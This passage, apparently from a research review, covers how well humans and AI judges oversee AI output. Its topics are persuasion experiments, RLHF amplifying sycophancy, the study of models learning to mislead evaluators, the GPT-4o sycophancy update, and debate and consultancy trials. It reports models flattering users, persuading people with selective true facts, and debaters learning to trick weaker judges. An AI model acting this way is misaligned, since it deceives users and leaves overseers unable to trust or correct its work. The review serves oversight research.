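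The people in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments were no better at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. A program checked the claims, and its mistakes would make any real relationship look weaker, but they are unlikely to hide a strong one.

Checking each claim doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model can mislead with true statements. Even when told to be accurate, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, though only about 6 per cent of its claims were clearly false. It could select suspicious facts and leave out the context that explained them. Of the three newer models in the table, Claude Opus 4.6 made the smallest share of false claims when promoting a theory (41 per cent, against over 80 per cent for the other two), yet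 it was the most convincing. An overseer who checks every fact in an AI system's defence of its work also has to ask what the system left out.

A fourth new model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory despite being instructed to promote it, so belief fell by 14 points. This protected people who couldn't have protected themselves, but only because the developer had built a model that behaved this way. Overseers can't rely on that protection, because their job is to catch the cases in which a model doesn't behave as its developer intended.

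People were more careful about what they would share publicly than about what they believed. Costello and colleagues had participants write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and say how likely they were to share it. Arguments against the theory made people much less willing to share posts supporting it, while arguments for it had little effect on what people would share, even when those arguments had changed their beliefs. Overseers might likewise judge more carefully if they have to sign their verdicts and defend them to colleagues, though no one in these experiments evaluated an AI system's work.

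False beliefs also proved easy to reverse. After the version of GPT-4o without safeguards had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and an AI corrected the false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. People may have recognised the better argument, which would be encouraging, or they may have gone along with whichever AI they talked to last, particularly after hearing that the first had deceived them. To find out, researchers would have to give some people the sound argument before the misleading one.

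## What happens when models are trained on human ratings

The persuasion experiments measured how an argument affects one person on one occasion. When developers train a model on people's ratings, the raters' mistakes also influence answers that no rater will read. These raters know that a machine wrote the text, and they judge its quality.

### From a choice to a training signal

In RLHF, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. People don't rate the answers in this second step because there are far more than they could read.

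Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. With this penalty, according to Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the ideal result of training is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

where β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

If a rater wrongly approves five answers in a hundred, the damage in a one-off test is limited to those five, but in training it depends on whether they have something in common that the reward model can learn.

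### Random and consistent errors

Suppose that raters prefer a correct answer to a wrong one 80 per cent of the time when they pay attention, but choose at random in 30 per cent of comparisons. The correct answer then wins 71 per cent of all comparisons. The gap between the two rewards, which is the natural logarithm of the odds that the correct answer wins, shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90. The correct answer still gets the higher reward, but developers need more comparisons to measure the smaller gap.

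Random errors in ratings don't average out completely when the number of comparisons is limited. Some bad answers then get high scores by luck, and training pushes the model towards high scores whatever the reason for them. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, so their analysis can't show how much this matters in practice.

Suppose raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, choosing them 55 per cent of the time even when the user is wrong. The reward gap is only 0.20, but if β is 10, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 7.4. A model that agreed with a false claim 20 per cent of the time before training would agree with it 65 per cent of the time afterwards. Collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't help, because the reward model would only learn the raters' bias more precisely.

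The result also depends on the starting model. If it agreed with the false claim only 1 per cent of the time, the same training would raise this to about 7 per cent. Near-unanimous choices also affect the average reward more than close ones. For example, raters might prefer agreeing answers 55 per cent of the time over nine in ten corrections, but only 5 per cent of the time over the remaining one, which is excellent. Correcting the user would then earn a higher average reward than agreeing.

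Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth. To see how often reward models encourage it, Shapira and colleagues used prompts in which a user either suggested a wrong answer to a factual question or objected to the model's answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored the answers with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers got the higher average score for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts.

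They then had a reward model pick the best of several answers from an ordinary model. Picking from more answers made the chosen answer more sycophantic on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest. Training on ratings can therefore make a model either more or less truthful, though the truthful answer scored higher on most of these prompts. The figure of 30 to 40 per cent may not hold when models answer without being instructed to agree or correct.

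### More approval without more correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether training on human ratings misleads people. The researchers trained small language models on two tasks and had people check work the models produced before and after training.

In the first task, the model answered a two-option question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge the answer. They were given the passage, but most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read it all. In the second task, the model wrote a program. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and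 didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, with two different reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on answers to this kind of question, and the other learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots. For programming, they had too few ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

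| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after training, although the share of correct outputs barely changed. When the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

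Evaluators might simply have become more lenient, but then they would have approved more of the correct outputs too. If the share of correct outputs stays the same, then

rise in approval − rise in error rate = 2 × share correct × rise in approval of correct outputs

The left side is about −10 points for the task-specific reward, 2 for the general one and 0 for programming. Evaluators therefore approved many more wrong outputs but hardly any more correct ones, so they became worse at telling the two apart. This is a worse result than in Liu and colleagues' persuasion experiment, where quiz takers became more willing to accept right and wrong answers alike.

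Evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds, up from 540), so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. The trained question-answering model invented statistics or picked out misleading quotations, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent than the untrained model's. Evaluators also marked more of its wrong answers as certainly correct. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests, which its faulty programs often passed.

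### What the critics found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and concluded that the training setup was badly flawed. During training on the questions, the program cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of examples no longer contained enough information to find the right answer, and the reward model was not given the passage at all. Because the language model could seldom work out the correct answer and the reward model could not identify it, training could reward little except sounding convincing.

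The critics repeated the training with the general reward, but used a newer model, gave both models the full passages and made some smaller changes. The trained model's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on the missing text and also on either the choice of model or minor details.

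Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations, and they retrained only one of the three models. They found a milder version of the same problem in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Wen and colleagues replied that missing information is realistic, because human evaluators often can't check everything either. That is a fair defence of using a reward model that can't see the passage, but a weaker defence of hiding the passage from the model that has to answer, since in most oversight problems the AI system knows more than the overseer.

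People did approve more of the trained models' wrong outputs, and Chandna and colleagues accept that the general risk is real. But their critique makes the experiment poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such models. Both papers give developers reason to check, before training on ratings, that the model has what it needs to find the right answer and that the raters have what they need to recognise it.

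### Confidence and length

Raters can give a model the wrong incentive even when nothing is missing from the training data. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of people mark specific errors in 900 texts, most of them by language models, and another group rate the same texts for overall quality. A refusal to answer lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because they take more work to find than a refusal.

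In a second experiment, the researchers instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, and checked 300 of the outputs themselves for each type of error to estimate the true error rates. Paid raters missed more factual errors in assertive text than in cautious text. The raters also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers had found fewer. A model trained on these ratings would lose reward for expressing doubt, including doubt that would have helped an overseer see where to check.

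Hosking and colleagues found that ratings of assertiveness and overall quality were strongly correlated (0.68), but the quality of an answer may also make it sound more assertive. They also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally highly. They call this second finding preliminary, and the models differed in many other ways.

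Raters also tend to choose longer answers. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared three large collections of human preferences and found that people favoured wordy answers over concise ones in all of them. The preference was about half as strong in Chatbot Arena-style data as in the collection where it was strongest. Preferring longer answers isn't necessarily a mistake, since they may contain more of what the reader wanted.

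To separate length from content, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to exaggerate length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness, one at a time. Three people and four reward models compared each rewritten answer with a plainer version. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose the exaggerated answers (a correlation of −0.12), while the reward models tended to rate them higher (0.36).

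The likely source is the reward models' training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers used jargon, people chose the one with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time. The reward models amplified this slight preference so much that it contradicted the human majority in more than half of the test pairs. Some of what looks like rater bias may therefore arise in the reward model, which can learn to reward length or jargon when the raters were rewarding something that usually came with it. Using AI systems as raters doesn't solve the problem. Three commercial models preferred the flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, while people chose it about half the time.

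### The parallel with telling humans from machines

When quality or authorship is hard to check, raters and the judges in discrimination experiments rely on features that are easy to see. Zhao and colleagues' judges used length to decide which answer came from an AI, and raters use it, at least in part, to decide which answer is better. Readers of online profiles took family stories as a sign of a human author, much as raters take an assertive tone as a sign of accuracy.

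But the raters knew they were evaluating AI systems, so failing to recognise a machine can't explain their mistakes. Experiments on telling humans from AI give us reason to suspect that raters depend on surface features, but they can't show which features raters reward or how many errors this makes them miss.

Training also changes how reliable a feature is. In a discrimination experiment the texts are fixed, so if length is a useful sign at the start, it stays useful throughout. But when raters reward length, the next model writes longer answers whether or not the extra text adds anything useful, so length becomes a less reliable sign of quality.

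### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied what predicts people's choices in 15,000 pairs of answers that the AI company Anthropic had collected. They used GPT-4 to compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then fitted a statistical model to the choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, and raters also favoured truthful answers. Any single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points.

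They then tested whether people can resist a persuasive answer that confirms a mistake. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they paired an answer that corrected the user with one that agreed, chosen from 4,096 attempts for being the most convincing. Five people judged each pair without internet access. People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. These raters didn't necessarily hold the misconceptions, so flattery can't be the whole explanation, and some of them probably couldn't tell which answer was true.

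The reward model Anthropic used for Claude 2 had the same weakness. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic answer above a helpful correction 45 per cent of the time. Sharma and colleagues also used it to select the best of 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. About 75 per cent of the answers selected for these misconceptions still endorsed the mistake, compared with about 25 per cent when a perfect judge of truth made the selection. But when the reward model was used to select answers from a model without that instruction, some kinds of sycophancy decreased.

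Raters look less biased overall in a newer study. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. They used a language model to judge how much each answer in three datasets agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in the table is how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

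| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable answer chosen, leaving out ties | Gap for valid factual claims | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers in the role of the user | 59% | 14.5 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | 59% | 14.2 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 52% | 4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter from raters. This is convincing for Community Alignment but less so for Chatbot Arena, where the preference for agreement was stronger for these invalid claims than for valid factual ones. A small average preference can also mislead, because training can amplify a consistent preference on one kind of prompt even if raters have none on others. A reward model trained on examples of people choosing agreement when the user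 is right may also learn to reward agreement in general.

The Chatbot Arena result fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, who expect ratings to favour agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. A user with a false belief is likely to think an answer that agrees with it is correct. The three datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so comparing them can't show whether this is the reason. Having users and independent raters judge the same answers would be an easy way to test it.

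### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes.

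The checks before release had looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI required measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it, while some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly contradicted OpenAI's written specification for its models.

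The user trial was a weak check because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested whether users approved of it. If users like being flattered, flattery raises both the new reward and the trial results, and a larger trial would only have made the company more confident. The expert testers were more useful because they compared the model with a standard of good behaviour.

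Chandna and colleagues think training on users' feedback differs in important ways from training on paid annotators' choices, so this episode isn't direct evidence about annotators. A user who clicks thumbs-up is often the person being flattered, and nobody has asked them to check the answer.

More recent evidence suggests that ordinary users can rate an assistant lower for showing independent judgement. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different instructions and measured how often it ended with the right answer after a simulated user had repeatedly pushed a wrong one. It did so 82 per cent of the time when told to put accuracy first, 60 per cent with no special instructions, and 9 per cent when told to agree with the user above all.

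They then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of these versions or a milder sycophantic one. On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first version lower than the default, by about 0.8 points for respect, 0.6 for satisfaction and 0.5 for trust. The default and the most sycophantic version got similar ratings.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so nobody in the experiment knowingly preferred a wrong answer. People may also have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone. If so, a politer version might keep its accuracy without losing approval. But a developer could not have learned from these users' ratings that the most sycophantic version abandoned correct answers far more often than the default. The developer would have to test the assistant on questions with known answers.

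## Whether debate and AI assistance make human judges more reliable

Raters often approve a wrong answer because they lack the knowledge or time to check it. Debate and related methods try to make up for this by having an AI system help the judge. The help comes from the kind of system that the judge has to check, so its most important effect is on verdicts when the system is wrong.

### How debate and consultancy work

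The two AI systems in a debate are usually copies of the same model, and each defends one of two answers over several rounds. Within a round, they may write at the same time, or one may reply to the other. In some experiments the judge can ask questions. In training, the debater whose answer the judge picks would receive the reward.

Debate relies on the assumption that truth is easier to defend than falsehood, even before a judge with limited knowledge. A debater with a false answer has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw the judge can recognise. The assumption can fail if the honest debater knows an argument is wrong but can't locate the mistake, or if the judge keeps making the same kind of error, which a debater can learn to exploit.

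Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which they assign a single AI system an answer that is right half the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues consider this a weak comparison. If debate does better, that mainly shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time.

Open consultancy, in which the model argues for whichever answer it selects, is harder to outperform. Today's models usually select the correct answer, so a judge who always agrees with them will score well, as in the OpenTrust example.

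### Why the early experiments disagreed

The early experiments used questions about long passages of text. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't make judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes both results in its review of earlier work.

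Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the passage from the judge, and found that judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive. According to Recchia and colleagues, consultancy had the opposite result, with stronger consultants winning more agreement and so making judges less accurate. A persuasive AI system therefore seems to help the judge only if an equally persuasive one is arguing against it.

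Hiding the passage from the judge probably makes debate look better than it would in most oversight work. The debaters can quote the passage, and if software verifies the quotations, the judge gets reliable evidence that may settle the question. But someone reviewing a research plan can usually read all of it and still not know whether it is sound. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when nothing was hidden from AI judges, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

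Debate length may matter less. In a small test by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, with an AI judge and 100 school mathematics problems, changing the number of turns made no significant difference. They point out that in theory extra turns help only with harder problems, so longer debates could still help with those.

### Claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a subject about which people already had strong opinions. Half of the 68 participants held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. Each participant first judged whether specific claims were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Participants then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds and judged the claim again. The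 AI systems had sources to cite. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts before and after the questioning, from 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges' views | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points among both people with mainstream views and sceptics. The paper describes a 15.2 per cent improvement for people with mainstream views, but that is the difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy, and about half of it arose because consultancy made these people less accurate. Among sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

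Consultancy did the most damage when judges started with the correct answer. They abandoned it in 51 per cent of the sessions in which the consultant argued against it. The next table uses the published figures to separate judges' skill from their willingness to agree. As with Liu and colleagues' quiz, rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit and rejecting a right one as a false alarm. In a debate, both answers have an advocate, so rejecting one means accepting the other and c is always 0.

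| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before consultancy | 61% | 38% | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| After consultancy | 37% | 16% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Before debate | 63% | 37% | 0.67 | 0 |
| After debate | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |

Debate made judges better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is what an overseer needs to do. Consultancy hardly changed this ability. It mainly made judges accept whatever the consultant argued, as Claude's arguments did in the quiz.

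Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure of how much a method favours honesty:

agent score difference = ln(p_true) − ln(p_false)

Here p_true is how strongly the judge believes an AI system that argues for the right answer, and p_false is the same measure for one that argues for the wrong answer. If strength of belief is measured by the share of judges who agreed, p_true − p_false rose from 0.54 to 0.85 in the debates and fell from 0.46 to 0.29 in the consultancies. A model rewarded for agreement would therefore have gained less from being right after a consultancy than if the judges had never heard from it.

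Debate also left judges with more realistic confidence than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering "50 per cent" scores 0.25, so judges did worse after consultancy than if they had given that answer every time.

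These are the most encouraging results for debate with human judges, but the 896 verdicts came from only 68 people, so simple tests that treat the sessions as independent probably overstate the certainty of the differences. The debaters also had scientific sources that the judges lacked, so the experiment has some of the same information gap as the hidden-passage studies.

### A larger experiment in 2026

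Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 play both debaters. They gave it no privileged information and relied instead on the difference in ability between the model and people who weren't experts on the subject. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, including mirror life and supersonic aircraft. For each, they wrote a false general belief and specific false claims consistent with it. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to accept a false claim about how the United States regulated them.

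In total, 507 people took part in five experiments. Each person picked the statement they thought was true, read one debate with three turns of at most 100 words per side, and picked again. With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028). With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which was not a significant change.

The improvement is evidence for debate, but the debate group started below chance, so judges who had forgotten everything and guessed would also have improved, to 50 per cent. The percentages fit groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. With groups that small, the confidence interval for accuracy after debate runs from about 47 to 67 per cent, which includes chance. The final gap of 9 points between debate and consultancy isn't statistically significant either (p is about 0.24). The debates may mostly have weakened misconceptions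 without making people much better at recognising the truth.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate on one claim improved judgement of a related claim on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, and they conclude that the debate helped. But the p-value was 1.0, so the experiment provides no real evidence that it did.

Groups were more accurate than individuals. When researchers combined several people's verdicts on the same debate in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. People who began with low confidence benefited more from debate, and verdicts given with high confidence afterwards were more reliable. By contrast, the Czech readers of AI text who received no feedback were least accurate when they were most certain. Hearing the case against an answer may partly substitute for feedback.

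### When help strengthens belief in a wrong answer

In the debates above, judges had no reason to think one side was more likely to be right. Overseers usually know which answer the AI system gave and that the system is often right. Recchia and colleagues recreated this situation in two studies.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They guessed, chatted with GPT-3.5 and then revised their answers. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. The chat raised people's accuracy from about 55 to 71 per cent, below the 75 per cent they would have scored by copying the model's direct answers.

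People moved towards the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, but they moved less when it was wrong. On average, the odds they gave its answer rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. Someone who started out undecided would have ended up 82 per cent sure of a right answer and 69 per cent sure of a wrong one.

Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. They deferred to the model less and were more accurate on the questions it got wrong. But the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance, and overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

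The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which people were right although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work against a model that is wrong but consistent, or one that deceives competently.

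The second study gave people more time and outside sources. The 106 participants, freelancers in the United Kingdom, each worked through 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They all saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning first, and its answer was right 75 per cent of the time. Half also saw a list of points to check that GPT-4 had written.

| Help with the questions | Correct answers |
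|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and its list of points to check | 73% |
| GPT-4's answer only | 74% |
| No AI help (10 people) | 73% |
| Always accepting GPT-4's answer | 75% |

Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened among the later participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims, including irrelevant ones.

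In one of the Lojban questions, for example, participants had to choose between two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", which differed only in the word for "cry". The model's list of recommended checks included whether the opening words meant "At the funeral, I". Those words were the same in both translations, so confirming their meaning might make the model seem reliable but couldn't show which translation was right. An overseer should check the claims that would be false if the answer were wrong.

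Experts thought only about 40 per cent of the model's suggestions were likely to help a non-expert. People who saw the list moved towards wrong answers as much as the others did but less towards right ones, so the list reduced their justified trust without protecting them from mistakes. It lowered accuracy significantly among the first 67 participants but not among the other 39, who had different instructions and the bonus.

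The small group without AI help did about as well as everyone else. Two of its ten members scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw GPT-4's answer, while two others scored 50 and 58 per cent. Ten people are too few to show that working alone is better, but an organisation could easily try having its best researchers form their own opinion before they see the system's answer.

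In an earlier experiment with more encouraging results, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people chatting with a model outperformed both the model alone and unassisted people. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people did worse when they had longer conversations with the model. The successful participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. This works as long as people know things the model doesn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

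Adding a human to an AI system can make the result worse. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' (2024) review of 106 experiments, in which people and AI systems working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI system was better than the people, the combination usually did worse than the AI system alone.

In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a modern model in which an oversight method beat open consultancy. The later experiment by Carro and colleagues was not such a test, because its consultants argued for assigned answers rather than choosing their own.

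### AI judges instead of people

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers may prefer to have a weaker but trusted model judge the debates. Rahman and colleagues tested AI judges on the COVID-19 claims and found that they were right 69.8 per cent of the time after a debate, about the same as people. When the researchers gave the AI judges human-like personas, accuracy rose to 78.5 per cent.

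Debate doesn't reliably help AI judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although the fall wasn't statistically significant. Both models were far more accurate before reading a debate than people were after reading one. The models probably knew many of the answers already, so these scores are weak evidence of how well they would judge arguments on questions they can't answer.

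Using more AI judges didn't significantly improve accuracy either. When panels of similar AI judges discussed a case, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong answer did, even when the correct judges had been more confident. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, so the choice of models seems to matter more than their number.

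Training can also teach debaters to exploit an AI judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning but also taught them to trick the judge. But they also cite Kenton and colleagues (2026), who found that training with debate led to less reward hacking (getting high scores without doing what the developers wanted) than ordinary training on AI feedback.

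### Judging research proposals

AI judges are especially appealing in AI safety research, which has few expert reviewers and few questions that a program can grade. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which research proposals experts prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' preferences 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other experts.

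Before the researchers selected the pairs, agreement based on the experts' initial scores was only 53 per cent, close to chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49 per cent afterwards. It reached 68 per cent only for preferences that an expert felt very confident about after discussion, and rose further when Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points between the scores. The 77 per cent figure therefore applies to unusually clear cases, and experts would probably agree much less about a typical pair of proposals.

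The score of 60 per cent is also weaker evidence of ability than it looks, because Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best of 19 models guessing at random would typically score about 60 per cent on 92 pairs. Fable 5 probably has some ability, because its score rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it could reason for longer, and it improved similarly when it scored proposals one at a time. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

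Agreement with experts may not be the right target, because nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research. The experts initially had about six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) avoided the need for expert preferences by creating the flaws themselves. They took experiments from well-regarded machine learning papers and had a model undermine each one with a small change, such as giving one method more tuning than its rival or letting test data leak into training. The typical change affected 2 per cent of a description of about 1,050 words. Models then had to choose the sounder version in each of 1,858 pairs.

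Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders of presentation 77.9 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Models often noticed the flaw in a proposal but explained it away. They treated a detailed description as a sign of rigour, accepted the flaw because the proposal disclosed it, or defended it as standard practice. Human raters make a similar mistake when they reward an assertive tone, but features that look like good science misled these models.

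Some of the models' apparent mistakes may be errors in the test. Reviewers with graduate training in machine learning checked a sample of 79 pairs that the three strongest models in an initial test had all got wrong, and confirmed the flaw in only 52. Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86 per cent of all the pairs are valid. The reviewers knew that one version had been altered and saw the differences highlighted, so the results don't show how well people find flaws without help or whether they would miss fewer than the models.

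The order of presentation affected many verdicts, so a verdict that changes when the order is reversed is a warning sign that overseers can easily check for. Based on the published accuracy figures, Opus 5 changed its answer in roughly 16 to 20 per cent of pairs and was wrong in both orders in only about 2 to 6 per cent. Someone who ran each comparison in both orders and sent the inconsistent ones to an expert would catch most of its mistakes.

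A flawed proposal rarely comes with a sound version to compare it with. When models scored each proposal separately, their accuracy fell by 4 to 19 points, and Opus 5 gave the sound version the higher score only 68.8 per cent of the time. Seeing both versions together evidently helped because the models could look for the flaw where the two differed.

Instructions can also direct a model's attention. Two models did better on difficult pairs when the researchers told them that one version contained a flaw, and better still when they named the type of flaw. Separate critiques of both versions also helped one of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, considerably. But every pair in this test contained a flawed version. A model told to look for a flaw in a sound proposal may convincingly describe one that isn't there, so anyone using such instructions should also try them on work known to be sound.

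## How to work out what judge error means for an oversight scheme

To predict what a human reviewer will miss and how much work their flags will create, you need to know how common flawed outputs are (the base rate), how often the reviewer catches them (the hit rate) and how often the reviewer flags outputs that have no flaw (the false-alarm rate). Discrimination experiments measure the last two, but for telling AI text from human text, and those rates may not apply to finding an AI system's mistakes.

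### Whether discrimination results apply to overseers

There is good reason to expect overseers to make some of the same mistakes as people trying to tell humans from AI. In both tasks, readers tend to judge by surface features such as fluency and length, and they can be confident when they are wrong.

A direct test of overseers found the same misplaced confidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each used an AI coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 of these defects, or 39 per cent. In 79 per cent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

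The main reason for doubt is that recognising where a text came from is different from judging its quality. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators read answers by doctors and by a chatbot to questions about drug treatment. They recognised the chatbot's answers 98.6 to 100 per cent of the time, perhaps because these were more than twice as long as the doctors' answers. Recognising them didn't show the evaluators which answers contained errors, and two other investigators checked for those separately.

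People can also judge truth well when they can't tell whether a human or an AI wrote the text. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people judged whether tweets were true and whether a real user or GPT-3 had written them. They couldn't distinguish the two sources, but they scored 0.92 at recognising false tweets by humans and 0.89 for those by GPT-3. These scores cover only false tweets, so they may partly reflect a readiness to call tweets false.

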